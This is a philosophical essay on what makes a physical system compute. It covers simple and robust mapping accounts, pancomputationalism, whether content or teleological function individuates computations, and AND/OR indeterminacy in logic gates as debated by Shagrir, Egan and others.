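# Selected Function, Computation and Representation in Neural Networks

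## Computation, content and function

Scientists describe computers, brains and artificial neural networks as computing. Philosophers of mind and of computer science ask what makes that description true of some physical things and false of others. A pocket calculator computes sums and a pebble apparently doesn't, even though both change state under the same laws of physics. Some philosophers think the difference lies at least partly in what the calculator's states stand for. Others think it lies in the calculator's function, which is the job its makers gave it. On this view, a brain's function is the job for which natural selection favoured it.

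An old-fashioned wall thermostat illustrates the dispute. It contains a strip of two metals bonded together. As the room cools, the strip curls, and at about 18 degrees it touches a contact, closes a circuit and starts the boiler. This behaviour fits a rule that maps cold to on and warm to off. Is it a fact about the thermostat that it computes this rule, rather than another rule or none? If so, does that fact depend on the curl of the strip meaning something, for instance that the room is cold?

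Physical computation here means processing physical states according to a rule that maps types of input state to types of output state. The vehicle is the physical state that the system processes, in this case the curl of the strip. Content is what a state represents, and it makes the state correct or incorrect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* gives the example of someone who glimpses crumpled paper blowing down a street and sees it as a cat. The mental state has the content *cat*, but its target is a piece of paper, so it misrepresents its target.

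It is harder to say whether a thermostat can make that sort of mistake. A hot lamp beside it will keep the boiler off even when the room is freezing. If the curl of the thermostat's metal strip represents the room's temperature, it is now wrong. If it represents the strip's own temperature, it is correct, and if it represents nothing, it can't be right or wrong.

To individuate a computation is to determine which computation a system performs, and therefore when two systems perform the same one. According to the semantic view, content at least partly determines this. The reason for appealing to content is easier to see after considering why a simpler proposal fails.

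### Why a mapping is too cheap

The simpler proposal requires only that the device match a formal description. Hilary Putnam put forward an early version in the 1960s, now known as the simple mapping account, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* spells it out. A physical system performs a computation if there is a mapping f from its physical states to the formal ones such that, for every step from a state s₁ to a state s₂ in the formal description, whenever the system is in a physical state p with f(p) = s₁, it next goes into a physical state p′ with f(p′) = s₂. Physical systems generally have uncountably many states, and a formal description has at most countably many, so in practice the mapping has to be from groups of physical states. The account runs into trouble because it puts no limit on how to form the groups.

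A rock in the morning sun warms from temperature T to T+1, then T+2, then T+3. A formal device has two states, 0 and 1, and switches between them at every step. If T and T+2 count as 0, and T+1 and T+3 count as 1, the rock goes through the states 0, 1, 0, 1. These transitions match the device's, so according to the simple mapping account, the rock has performed the device's computation.

Rocks are not a special case. Ian Hinckfuss had earlier suggested that the microscopic activity in a pail of water might, by chance, briefly match a human program. In 1988 Putnam gave the first rigorous argument of this kind. He argued that any ordinary physical system that interacts with its surroundings implements every finite automaton (a formal machine with finitely many states) that has no inputs or outputs. He divided the system's history into one stretch for each step in the automaton's sequence of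 states, then grouped the stretches so that their labels followed that sequence. Inputs and outputs weaken the result, because the mapping has to respect them as well, but infinitely many automata still fit any given pairing of input with output.

Unlimited pancomputationalism is the view that every sufficiently complex system performs every computation, or at least a huge number of unrelated ones. If it is true, then it is unremarkable that the thermostat computes its rule, since the wall behind it does too. Limited pancomputationalism is the much weaker claim that everything computes something, and that each system's objective properties determine what it computes. People tend to conflate the two as "everything is a computer", but only the unlimited claim threatens the idea that there is a fact about what a given device computes.

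A common repair is to restrict which mappings count. Jack Copeland objects that Putnam's mappings are made after the fact, by starting from the computation and dividing up the system to fit it. Copeland and David Chalmers also require the mapping to hold under conditions that didn't occur. The rock fails this test, since a rock at temperature T in the evening won't go on to T+1. It also fails a causal test, because the sun causes T+1 and the rock's being at T doesn't. The thermostat passes both tests, because the strip would have curled further if the room had been colder, and the curling does close the circuit.

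These restrictions rule out the arbitrary mappings but not limited pancomputationalism, since nearly everything has some causal structure that a formal description can match. Chalmers accepts this consequence. Critics object that it makes the claim that brains compute uninteresting, and that it implies an absurd number of computations. For example, one can model a galaxy as a grid of cells that update in steps, with large or small cells and long or short steps, and the galaxy would apparently be performing all of these computations at once. (Modelling a thing on a computer doesn't make it a computer, any more than simulating a storm shows that the storm computes.) The limited pancomputationalist can reply that the particular computation a system performs explains its behaviour, rather than the mere fact that it computes. That seems a fair reply to the first objection, but it helps much less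 with the second, because a theory on which one system performs indefinitely many computations leaves open which of them explains the system's behaviour.

Neal Anderson and Gualtiero Piccinini have since proposed a stricter test, called the robust mapping account. Each physical state must carry exactly as much information about the course of the computation as the formal state it corresponds to. The rock's temperature carries too much, because one can tell from T+2, but not from the label 0 alone, that this is the second 0 of the run. Anderson and Piccinini argue that their test rules out many mappings that the causal test allows.

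### Content as a restriction

The semantic view adds a different restriction by requiring computational states to represent something. On most versions, what they represent also helps to determine which computation the system performs. Jerry Fodor's slogan for the view was "no computation without representation". Coelho Mollo, in *Why go for a computation-based approach to cognitive representation*, follows Mark Sprevak in calling it the received view, and attributes part of its appeal to the pancomputationalist threat. Presumably, relatively few things represent, so relatively few will count as computing, including brains and laptops but not the rock.

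How well the semantic view limits what counts as computing depends on how scarce content is. On some theories, a state represents whatever it carries information about, and the rock's temperature carries information about the sun. If we combine such a theory with the semantic view, the rock counts as computing again. The result is worse if content depends only on how an observer chooses to interpret things, because the unlimited claim then returns as well.

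The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on physical computation reports two further objections to the semantic view that have less to do with scarcity. The first is that the mathematical theory of computation, from which the idea of computation came, doesn't seem to presuppose that the symbols on a Turing machine's tape represent anything. The second is that many activities that handle representations, such as painting a picture or recording a speech, don't seem to be computations. To say which of them are, a defender of the semantic view may need a non-semantic account of computation, and it would then be fair to ask why that account isn't enough by itself. Neither objection is decisive. A defender can answer the first by saying that theorems about abstract machines don't settle what makes a physical device perform one computation and not another.

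Defenders of the view also disagree about which contents count. In one thought experiment, two creatures are physically identical, but one is surrounded by water and the other by a different substance that looks and behaves the same. The same internal state occurs in the first creature when it deals with water and in the second when it deals with the substitute. Externalists say the two creatures are in computational states of different types, because their states refer to different things. Internalists say the types are the same, because nothing inside the creatures differs. Frances Egan agrees with the internalists' verdict, but her reason is that the contents that matter are mathematical. They are the numbers and functions that a theory of the system assigns to its states, and they are the same in both creatures.

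### What a part is for

The rival to content is teleological function, or purpose, which is what an item is supposed to do because of past selection or design. A heart pumps blood and thumps with every beat, but only pumping is its function, even though doctors find the thumping useful. On the selected-effects theory, the difference is historical, because an item's function is the effect for which selection favoured items of its kind. Hearts exist now partly because ancestral hearts pumped blood, which helped their owners survive and breed, whereas the thumping was only a by-product.

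Larry Wright proposed a looser definition in the 1970s. Roughly, an effect is a thing's function if the thing produces that effect and is there because it does. Suppose a man grips a pole and a current runs through him, which stops him from letting go. His grip persists because it lets the current through, so by Wright's original definition, letting the current through is the grip's function. This is absurd, and Wright later amended the definition. Other philosophers included selection in theirs. In 1991, Karen Neander defined an organ's function as what organs of that type did to help an organism's ancestors leave descendants, where this led natural selection to favour the underlying genes. Some philosophers also require the selection to be recent, so that on their view a penguin's flippers no longer have the function of flight.

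The theory is useful here because it allows for failure. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping, because its history hasn't changed, so it counts as malfunctioning. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996), philosophers usually want a theory of function to allow for malfunction, explain why the trait exists, and exclude accidental benefits (noses hold up spectacles, but that isn't what they are for). Not every rival theory allows for malfunction. Robert Cummins defines a part's function as its contribution to some capacity of the larger system, so on his account a heart with a hole in it that can't sustain the circulation just lacks the function. Other theories appeal to a part's role in keeping the organism going, or to its likely future contribution. Whichever theory one prefers, an account of computation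 based on function needs some notion of malfunction. Otherwise it has no standard by which a calculator that gives 5 for 2 + 2 has gone wrong.

Thermostats don't reproduce, so their functions can't come from natural selection and need a different source. *Function and Teleology* uses the example of windshield wipers, whose capacity to clear water explains why manufacturers put them on cars. Similarly, the function of a laptop's trackpad is to move the cursor because its designer or user intended it to. But intentions have content. A designer who wants a strip to switch on a boiler already represents boilers, so if functions come from design, computation is independent of the content of the device's own states but not of content altogether. Natural selection involves no such intentions, which is why philosophers who want to explain content without presupposing it rely on selection. Coelho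 Mollo expects that any functions in a future artificial intelligence would depend on minds, either directly through the purposes of designers and users or indirectly through the artificial processes that produced the system.

Two distinctions help specify which facts about a device bear on its function. The first is between narrow and wide accounts, which draw the system's boundary differently. A narrow account identifies the thermostat's computation using only facts inside the casing, such as how far the strip bends and when the contact closes. A wide account may also use facts about the surroundings, such as whether the wires lead to a boiler or a cooling fan. The second is between proximal and distal functions, which differ in how far along the causal chain they lie. The heart's proximal function is to contract. Moving blood is more distal, and delivering oxygen to the tissues is more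 distal still. The two distinctions are independent, since delivering oxygen is distal for the heart but still happens inside the animal.

### Networks, briefly

An artificial neural network consists of many simple arithmetical units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit takes in numbers from other units, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the results and passes on a number that depends on the total. The weights stay fixed while the network is in use, but the activations, which are the units' numerical states, change with every input. The activations are the natural candidates for vehicles.

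A training program, rather than an engineer, sets each weight. It runs the network on many examples and calculates a loss, a single number that measures how far the outputs are from the ones wanted. It then changes each weight w slightly in the direction that lowers the loss L, typically to w − η ∂L/∂w, where η is a small step size, and repeats this a huge number of times. The engineers intend the finished network to do well on the task, but they generally have no intentions about an individual unit, such as unit 4,017. Whether training gives such a unit a function, in anything like the sense in which the heart has one, is a separate question.

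Researchers often look for content in activations by training a probe, a small model that predicts some property of the input from the activations alone. For example, a probe might predict whether a sentence is in the past tense. If it succeeds, the activations carry information about tense. Further argument is needed to show that they represent tense, because a rock's temperature also carries information about the sun without representing it.

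### Three readings of "apart from content"

Philosophers who say that computation is independent of content may mean any of three things.

- The definitional reading is that one can state what it is to compute, and what makes a computation this one rather than that one, without mentioning what any state represents. The mechanistic view, on which a computing system is a mechanism whose function is to compute, is an attempt at such a statement.
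- The existence reading is that some actual systems compute although their states have no content.
- The explanatory reading is that computation helps to explain how states come to have content, and not the reverse. Coelho Mollo defends this one, and borrows from Marcin Miłkowski a reversal of Fodor's slogan: no representation without computation.

The existence and definitional readings are easy to confuse. The blog post *Does Every Physical System Compute?* rejects the semantic view on the ground that computation does not in fact require representation. That sounds like the existence reading, but someone who held only the definitional reading could write the same sentence.

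The definitional reading doesn't imply the existence reading. Computation might be definable without mentioning content even if every computing system has content, just as a biologist can define having a heart without mentioning kidneys even if every animal with a heart also has kidneys. The existence reading is also not all that a defender of function needs. One thermostat that computes without representing would refute Fodor's slogan, but content might still be the only thing that settles which computation some other systems perform.

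The explanatory reading is stronger than either of the other two. It requires the definitional reading, at least for the systems whose content it sets out to explain, because if one had to know the contents of a system's states to determine what it computes, explaining those contents by the computation would be circular. It therefore matters whether function can determine what a system computes in difficult cases. The standard example is a logic gate whose physical behaviour fits more than one logical rule equally well.

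## One device that computes several functions

Engineers build digital computers from logic gates, electronic components that take in one or more voltages and put out another. They usually describe each voltage as standing for 0 or 1, so that the gate applies a logical rule. *The indeterminacy of computation* (Fresco, Copeland and Wolf, 2021) describes a gate with two inputs whose output is high (1.0 to 1.5 V) if both inputs are high, and low (0.2 to 0.7 V) otherwise. The rule this gate applies depends on whether high stands for 1 or for 0.

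| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | If high is 1 and low is 0 | If high is 0 and low is 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| low | high | low | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| high | low | low | 1, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| high | high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 0, 0 → 0 |

If high stands for 1, the output is 1 only when both inputs are 1, so the gate computes AND. If high stands for 0, the output is 0 only when both inputs are 0, so the same gate computes inclusive OR, which is true when either or both inputs are true. The last column gives the complete truth table for OR, though its cases are in an unusual order.

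This is interpretative indeterminacy. The gate's physical states fall into two clear types, low and high, but which value each type stands for is left open. Engineers usually let high stand for 1, but only by convention. The engineer Ralph Slutz gave essentially the same example in about 1950, decades before philosophers took it up.

### Which functions change under the swap

Exchanging 0 and 1 throughout a truth table turns a function f into its dual, f*(x, y) = NOT f(NOT x, NOT y). If f is AND, then f*(x, y) is NOT (NOT x AND NOT y), which is 0 only when x and y are both 0, so f* is OR. Exclusive or (XOR), which gives 1 when exactly one input is 1, turns into equivalence, which gives 1 when the inputs match.

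Some functions, such as NOT, are their own duals, so the swap doesn't change them. Another is majority with three inputs, where the output is high if at least two inputs are high, and low otherwise.

| Number of high inputs | Output | If high is 1 | If high is 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | low | no 1s → 0 | three 1s → 1 |
| 1 | low | one 1 → 0 | two 1s → 1 |
| 2 | high | two 1s → 1 | one 1 → 0 |
| 3 | high | three 1s → 1 | no 1s → 0 |

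Both right-hand columns describe the majority function, because each gives 1 when two or three inputs are 1 and 0 when fewer are. Once we sort the voltages into high and low, the device computes majority whatever high and low stand for.

Self-dual functions are rare. A self-dual function gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs, so choosing the outputs for half the rows of its table fixes the rest. Only 4 of the 16 functions of two inputs are self-dual, and each of those copies or inverts one input and ignores the other. With three inputs, 16 of the 256 functions are self-dual. Fresco and colleagues show that a circuit made entirely of self-dual parts always computes a self-dual function. They also note that adding a single AND/OR gate can be enough to make a whole circuit indeterminate.

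The problem also arises in arithmetic. Papayannopoulos, Fresco and Shagrir's *On Two Different Kinds of Computational Indeterminacy* describes a device that adds numbers, so that inputs of 2 and 3 give 5. If each state x stands for 2ˣ instead of x, the inputs are 4 and 8 and the output is 32, so the device multiplies. Slide rules worked this way. The user added two lengths, but the scale was logarithmic, so the result was a product.

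Fresco and colleagues don't think any of this needs a solution. They speculate that brains exploit it by using one neural circuit for several tasks, each of which relies on a different function of the circuit. But they think it makes more work for scientists. Suppose recordings from an insect suggest that some group of neurons computes AND. Before citing this to explain the insect's behaviour, a scientist would have to rule out OR, for instance by studying the neighbouring neurons. Fresco and colleagues object to saying only that the group computes "AND or OR", though easier, because this is less informative than either hypothesis alone and would end the investigation too early. They are probably right about the investigation, but it is less clear what the more specific hypothesis adds once one knows how the neurons respond to their inputs and what their neighbours do.

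### Three voltage levels

Oron Shagrir devised a circuit in which, unlike in the gate above, it isn't obvious which voltages belong together. It has three voltage levels, here 1–2 V, 3–4 V and 5–6 V. *The Nature of Physical Computation* (Shagrir, 2022) uses different figures, but the choice doesn't affect the example. The output is 1–2 V when both inputs are 1–2 V, 5–6 V when both are 5–6 V, and 3–4 V for every other combination.

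Describing the circuit in terms of 0 and 1 requires sorting its three voltage levels into two groups. A threshold between 4 and 5 V counts 1–2 V and 3–4 V as 0 and 5–6 V as 1. A threshold between 2 and 3 V counts 1–2 V as 0 and both 3–4 V and 5–6 V as 1.

| Input 1 (V) | Input 2 (V) | Output (V) | Upper threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–2 | 1–2 | 1–2 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| 1–2 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
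| 1–2 | 5–6 | 3–4 | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| 3–4 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 3–4 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 3–4 | 5–6 | 3–4 | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 5–6 | 1–2 | 3–4 | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| 5–6 | 3–4 | 3–4 | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| 5–6 | 5–6 | 5–6 | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

With the upper threshold, only the last row gives 1, so the circuit computes AND; with the lower threshold, only the top row gives 0, so it computes OR. The difference comes from whether 3–4 V is grouped with the level below it or the level above. It doesn't come from swapping labels, since both columns assign 1 to the higher voltages. This openness in how physical states can be grouped into computational types is called abstract indeterminacy, or functional indeterminacy by Papayannopoulos and colleagues.

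Not every grouping of voltage levels gives a function. Suppose we put the two outer levels, 1–2 V and 5–6 V, into a group X and leave 3–4 V by itself as Y. Two inputs of 1–2 V give 1–2 V, which is in X, but an input of 1–2 V with one of 5–6 V gives 3–4 V, which is in Y. All of these inputs are in X, yet the outputs are in different groups, so the grouping doesn't define a function from input groups to output groups. Papayannopoulos and colleagues mention this grouping as theoretically available for a similar circuit of their own, but it fails there for a similar reason.

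Three levels can be grouped in only five ways. Grouping the two outer levels together fails, and grouping all three leaves nothing to compute. The remaining groupings give AND, OR and the three-valued function that keeps the levels separate. This is far more limited than Putnam's result, on which an ordinary object implements every automaton without inputs and outputs, but it is harder to dismiss. Putnam's groupings were arbitrary, whereas these put neighbouring voltages together and hold for every input the circuit could receive. The causal tests that ruled out the rock therefore don't rule out either threshold.

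Because AND and OR are duals, a sceptic could suspect that the two thresholds in this example just produce the labelling problem again in a more complicated way. Another of Shagrir's circuits avoids this objection. It gives 5–6 V when exactly one input is at 5–6 V, 1–2 V when both inputs are at 1–2 V, and 3–4 V otherwise. It computes XOR with the upper threshold and OR with the lower one, and no swap of labels turns XOR into OR. In yet another of his circuits, both thresholds give AND, but when both inputs are at 3–4 V, the circuit computes 0 from two 0s under the upper threshold and 1 from two 1s under the lower one.

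Gates like these can be combined into larger devices. A standard device for adding two binary digits sends both to an AND gate and an XOR gate. For 1 and 1, the AND gate gives 1 and the XOR gate gives 0, so the output is 10, which is binary for two. If we build this device from Shagrir's three-level circuits, it adds when we use the upper threshold. With the lower threshold, the same device is a pair of OR gates, and it gives 11 for 1 and 1.

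### Shagrir's argument that content decides

*The Indeterminacy of Computation* (Copeland and Shagrir, 2026) defines indeterminacy as the case where a fixed physical system potentially computes several functions and there is no fact about which of them it is actually computing. Taken literally, this definition implies that even content couldn't determine the function. Shagrir's argument for the semantic view needs only the weaker claim that no fact about the system's internal physics determines it. The argument has four premises.

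1. One physical system can implement several automata at the same time.
2. When we classify systems by what they compute, we may count one of these automata in one context and a different one in another.
3. So something has to determine which automaton counts in a given context.
4. At least part of what determines it is the content of the system's states.

He concludes that content helps to individuate computations, but he doesn't claim that implementation depends on content. We can tell from the circuits alone that his three-level adder implements both the adding automaton and the pair of ORs, whatever its voltages stand for.

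The argument depends mostly on the claim about context. Suppose I add with the three-level adder and you add with an ordinary two-level one, which can't also serve as a pair of OR gates. Shagrir thinks we would surely say that our machines perform the same computation. If I then used mine for something else that relies on its being a pair of OR gates, he thinks we would say that they now compute different things. He gives a similar example of a sensor moved from a visual system to an auditory one, where the new task relies on a different automaton.

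Shagrir argues that implementing an automaton isn't enough to determine what a device computes, so something further must select between the automata it implements. One objection is that we can classify a piece of wood and a piece of metal together because they have the same temperature, without an extra fact to select temperature from their other properties. Shagrir replies that a classification by temperature must put the wood and the metal together, whereas a classification by computation can separate two devices that both implement the adding automaton.

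The voltages can't determine which automaton is relevant, because they are the same under both groupings. Shagrir suggests that content does. Suppose that a sensor's 1–2 V and 3–4 V ranges both represent apples and its 5–6 V range represents oranges. Then the upper threshold gives the relevant automaton. If we move the sensor to a place where 3–4 V also represents oranges, the lower threshold does. But if we only swap the fruits in the first case, so that the two lower ranges represent oranges and the top one apples, Shagrir agrees that the computation stays the same.

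So all that matters here about content is which states share it. This fixes the groups but not their labels, since neither apples nor oranges are naturally 0 or 1. To choose between AND and OR for a fixed grouping, Shagrir needs a different kind of content. He sometimes uses the numbers zero and one, which settle the labels, but only because the contents are now the labels themselves.

### Egan's reply

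Shagrir gives a more realistic example of the labelling problem in a commentary on Egan's book *Deflating Mental Representation*. Egan thinks mathematical content matters. She also allows more specific content, such as content about apples, but calls it a "gloss", which helps us see how the computation bears on what we want explained but isn't part of the theory. She has held something like this view since the 1990s. Shagrir's earlier paper *Content, Computation and Externalism* quotes her as writing in 1995 that content has no role in classifying states within computational theories.

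*On Egan's Conception of Computation*, Shagrir's commentary, describes a two-level gate whose output is high if at least one input is high. Two sensors on the left and right of a robot arm's grasping surface supply the inputs, and the output controls the arm. The system can be wired so that contact produces a high voltage and a high output moves the arm, or so that contact produces a low voltage and a low output moves it.

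| Contact | If contact gives high: inputs → output | Arm | If contact gives low: inputs → output | Arm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| neither side | low, low → low | still | high, high → high | still |
| left only | high, low → high | moves | low, high → high | still |
| right only | low, high → high | moves | high, low → high | still |
| both sides | high, high → high | moves | low, low → low | moves |

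With the high wiring, the arm moves if either side is touched, and the natural explanation is that the gate computes OR. With the low wiring, the arm moves only if both sides are touched, and the natural explanation is that the gate computes AND. The gate is the same in both cases, so the difference must lie outside it. Shagrir locates it in what the voltages represent. In one arrangement a high input represents pressure on its side of the surface, and in the other a low input does.

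Egan replies in *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* that the gate's internal causal organisation determines how it responds to any given voltages. She agrees that facts outside the gate explain why the arm behaves differently in the two arrangements, but she says these are causal facts about voltages and movements, not facts about what represents what. They may make it convenient to describe the voltages as representing pressure, but this description doesn't explain the arm's behaviour. Once we have specified how the gate behaves at each voltage, she thinks, we don't need content to determine what it computes.

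This seems right as far as the wiring goes. I can work out every entry in the table from the wiring and the gate, without knowing that a voltage represents anything. I am less sure that the wiring determines the labels. With the high wiring, the arm moves if there is contact on the left *or* the right. Equivalently, it stays still if there is no contact on the left *and* none on the right, and on that description the gate computes AND. To get OR, we have to treat contact and movement as the positive cases.

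Content has the same problem, though. On Shagrir's own account, the high wiring makes a low input represent the absence of pressure on one side, so it is just as accurate to say that the gate computes AND over absences. If it is arbitrary to treat contact as the 1, it is equally arbitrary to treat "there is contact" as the content that counts. Egan's causal facts therefore seem to do as much to solve the labelling problem as Shagrir's contents do.

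Egan's reply leaves her with an awkward choice. If the wiring makes the gate an OR gate in one robot and an AND gate in another, its computation depends partly on things outside it. If the gate performs the same computation in both robots, then "AND" and "OR" are part of how we describe it. In that case, it is hard to see how the mathematical function can be part of the theory while the apples are only a gloss. Shagrir presses this second point in his commentary. Egan answers that the gate's behaviour leaves nothing indeterminate, which doesn't really address his objection.

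The grouping problem is harder for her. Suppose we connect Shagrir's three-level circuit to an arm. If the arm moves only when the output is 5–6 V, the causal facts do seem to support the upper threshold, and with it AND. But now suppose that the arm swings by less than 45 degrees at 1–2 V, by 45 to 90 degrees at 3–4 V, and by more than 90 degrees at 5–6 V. We know all the causal facts, and we still can't tell whether to count the middle swing with the small one or the large one. Egan's reply discusses only the two-level gate. If we applied it here, the full description of the circuit's behaviour would be the nine-row table, which doesn't favour either threshold. She could say that this table is the computation and that we needn't choose. That is a coherent position, but it's a different reply from saying that causal facts make the choice. (Piccinini thinks that such a circuit would normally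 be performing the three-valued function, as its most demanding task, and other philosophers look for the answer further out in the environment.)

Shagrir considers looking further out, at what each swing reaches. Perhaps only the large swing reaches an apple. But the middle swing might reach small apples, which again raises the question of what to group together. He leaves open whether facts of this kind could settle the question, but says that nobody has shown that they do and that content offers a simpler solution.

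It is simpler partly because Shagrir stipulates the contents. One could equally ask what makes 3–4 V represent oranges rather than small oranges. Shagrir argues in defence that both sides already accept that computing systems often have content, and disagree only about whether it affects what they compute. That's fair, but it doesn't show that the contents of real systems are definite enough to determine which function those systems compute. As Fresco and colleagues point out, the semantic solution presupposes a theory of representation, and the nature of representation is itself a difficult and disputed problem.

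Shagrir also describes a device in which content and causal role point to different functions. Both 3–4 V and 5–6 V represent oranges and 1–2 V represents apples, but the arm moves only at 5–6 V. To explain how the device sorts fruit, we will cite OR, because the states of the OR gate match the two contents. He argues that anyone who accepts this as a computational explanation has used content to determine which computation is relevant. Anyone who rejects it has to deny that computational theories explain tasks such as detecting the edges of objects, which vision scientists think they do. This is a good argument against the claim that causal role always determines the relevant computation. However, Shagrir grants that AND might still be what explains the arm. We seem to get OR when we ask about the fruit and AND when we ask about the arm, which is at least as much evidence that the choice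 depends on the question as that it depends on content.

### Do we have to choose?

Several philosophers deny that a computing system has to be either an AND gate or an OR gate. Piccinini says that when observers relabel the types of state, they change neither how the system works nor what it can do. Shagrir lists philosophers who likewise leave the choice of labels out of computational theories, including Klein in the forthcoming paper *Computational Individuation: Isomorphism, Not Indeterminacy*. Two tables are isomorphic if renaming the entries of one turns it into the other, and the AND and OR readings of a single gate are isomorphic.

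This seems to me the most natural response for the simple gate, but it can't deal with the grouping problem, because XOR and OR aren't isomorphic. Shagrir's circuit computes one or the other depending on the threshold.

Dewhurst (2016), in *Individuation Without Representation*, deals with both problems by individuating computations physically. He concedes that we can't tell whether a gate is an AND or an OR until we know what its states represent. But he thinks this is a question about logic, and that a gate's computation is just its pattern of voltage changes. A gate that gives 5 V only for two inputs of 5 V has a mirror image that gives 0 V only for two inputs of 0 V. Either could serve as an AND gate in some machine, but if we put both into one machine, we could tell them apart without knowing what the voltages stood for. On this view, the three-level circuit computes whatever its nine-row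 table describes.

The drawback of Dewhurst's view is that very few devices compute the same thing. A three-level adder and a two-level adder perform different computations, even if we use both to add. Dewhurst accepts this and says that they share an algorithm but not a computation. Fresco and colleagues object that, on his view, an electrical AND gate and a hydraulic one don't compute the same function, and neither do two electrical AND gates if one runs at 0–10 V and the other at 50–100 V. Dewhurst himself worries that no two physical systems would be computationally equivalent, since no two are physically identical. He suggests that the relevant experts could say which physical differences matter, as they do when they compare two people's hearts and arteries. Shagrir answers that if a system's only computational property is its complete physical structure, the experts have no properties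 to select from. In *Mechanistic Computational Individuation without Biting the Bullet* (2019), Fresco and Miłkowski argue that philosophers who share Dewhurst's mechanistic approach needn't give up computational equivalence as he does.

Doherty also raised a more abstract objection to individuating computations by structure alone. He argued in 2021 that if the digits 0 and 1 can trade places, and a digit is nothing more than its place in a structure, then 0 and 1 are the same digit, which would make binary computation impossible. Philosophers of mathematics face the same problem with i and −i, the two square roots of −1, because swapping them throughout the complex numbers preserves the structure. Doherty and Dewhurst have since defended structuralism by adapting David Hilbert's early work on mathematical structure, although they acknowledge that their view might still imply a form of pancomputationalism.

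The objection does not obviously apply to a single AND/OR gate. In the gate at the start of this section, one low input is enough to make the output low, but one high input isn't enough to make it high. The two levels therefore play different structural roles, whatever we call them. They are interchangeable in the majority device, which is rather odd, since that was the device whose function didn't depend on the labels. Even that device responds differently to three highs than to three lows, so it has two types of state.

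Coelho Mollo proposed a less restrictive version of Dewhurst's view in 2018. He replaces the voltages in the nine-row table with letters, such as A for the highest level, B for the middle and C for the lowest, and identifies the computation with the resulting pattern. A hydraulic device with three pressure levels could have the same pattern and so perform the same computation. On this view, AND and OR are logical descriptions, which may well depend on content or on the surroundings, but computational individuation is more basic and depends on neither. A three-level device and a two-level device never compute the same thing. Coelho Mollo thinks this is the right result because the extra level makes the three-level device considerably more versatile.

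Shagrir has two objections to this. First, he imagines a factory that makes sensors, all of which do their job by implementing a certain automaton. Someone then discovers that a few of them distinguish an extra level, and so implement other automata as well. He thinks we would still say that all the sensors perform the same computation. Second, scientists routinely cite the less basic functions in their explanations. They say that a machine adds because it contains an AND gate and an XOR gate, and this explains the adding equally well whether or not each gate has a third level. Coelho Mollo can say that these are good logical explanations and not computational ones, but then rather little of what scientists call computational explanation would count as computational.

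The other difficulty is deciding how many letters to use. Real voltages vary continuously, and a sensitive enough meter would probably show the circuit responding slightly differently to 1.2 V and 1.8 V. If we count that difference, the circuit has more than three levels, and other circuits of the same make may have different levels. If we ignore it, we need a reason that doesn't also justify ignoring the difference between 3–4 V and 5–6 V. Shagrir raises a version of this problem, and it is worse for analogue devices, which don't have separate levels.

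Curtis-Trudel (2022), in *The ~In~Determinacy of Computation*, keeps the scientists' explanations but gives up the idea that a system's computation is fixed absolutely. He argues that what a system computes is determinate only relative to a labelling scheme, a context-specified way of regarding the system as a computer. The three-level circuit computes AND relative to one scheme and OR relative to another, much as the same floor is the first floor in London and the second in New York. Nobody thinks this makes the floor's location indeterminate. The view also fits Shagrir's fruit-sorting arm, where the two questions call for different schemes.

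Shagrir suspects that positions of this kind aren't realist enough for someone like Egan, who thinks that computational structures are as real as maps. This may not matter much for a calculator, since its designers chose a scheme when they printed numerals on the keys, but nobody chose one for an insect's neurons. If the scheme comes from the scientist studying them, then what the insect computes depends partly on what the scientist wants to know. Otherwise, something about the insect must settle which differences in voltage its neurons are supposed to respond to.

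## Computing as a mechanism's function

If something about the insect determines which voltages its neurons are supposed to tell apart, an obvious candidate is the neurons' function. The mechanistic view starts from this idea. Piccinini, Marcin Miłkowski and Coelho Mollo, who have defended slightly different versions of the view, hold that a computing system is a mechanism with the teleological function of computing, whether or not its states have content.

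Philosophers of science use "mechanism" to mean a set of parts whose activities and arrangement together produce some phenomenon. The water cycle and the circulation of the blood are both mechanisms. Each part has a causal role, which a scientist can describe without asking what the part ought to do. The parts of the water cycle have only causal roles, so if new cities reduce evaporation, the cycle changes but doesn't malfunction, whereas a diseased heart does.

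Piccinini's *Computing Mechanisms* defines a computing mechanism as one whose function is to turn one string of digits into another by following a general rule. The result may also depend on the mechanism's internal states. A string is an ordered list of digits, such as a series of high and low voltages. His 2015 book *Physical Computation* gives a broader definition that also covers analogue and quantum computers. On this definition, a mechanism computes by processing vehicles according to a rule that is sensitive only to differences between their parts along certain dimensions of variation. In a logic gate, the relevant dimension is voltage, and the colour of the wires doesn't affect which output the rule assigns.

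Coelho Mollo keeps most of this but gives mechanisms a smaller role. In his version, a system's functional organisation determines what it computes, and the mechanism explains how that system, with its particular materials, computes it. The change answers a dilemma that Sabrina Haimovici posed in 2013. If a computational explanation leaves out the materials, mechanists seem to have to call it a mere sketch of a mechanism. If it includes them, a silicon device and a hydraulic one can't perform the same computation.

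None of these definitions refers to content, but they all depend on a theory of function. Fuentes, in *Computational Systems as Higher-order Mechanisms*, quotes Piccinini's 2020 definition, on which a part's function is a causal role that regularly contributes to a goal of organisms, such as survival. Function in this sense depends on what such parts do now rather than on past selection. If an exact copy of a brain came together by chance, it would have no functions on the selected-effects theory, and so would compute nothing. Piccinini's theory allows that it could compute, provided it helped its owner survive. Coelho Mollo wants the mechanistic view to work with either theory.

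### Three jobs for function

In *Are There Teleological Functions to Compute?*, Coelho Mollo describes three things that the mechanistic view would put at risk if it gave up teleological function. One is the special status of computing among the things a system does. A laptop computes and gives off heat, and an engineer could explain either by breaking the laptop down into parts. If the laptop is for computing, computing has a special status that heating doesn't, whatever the engineer wants to know.

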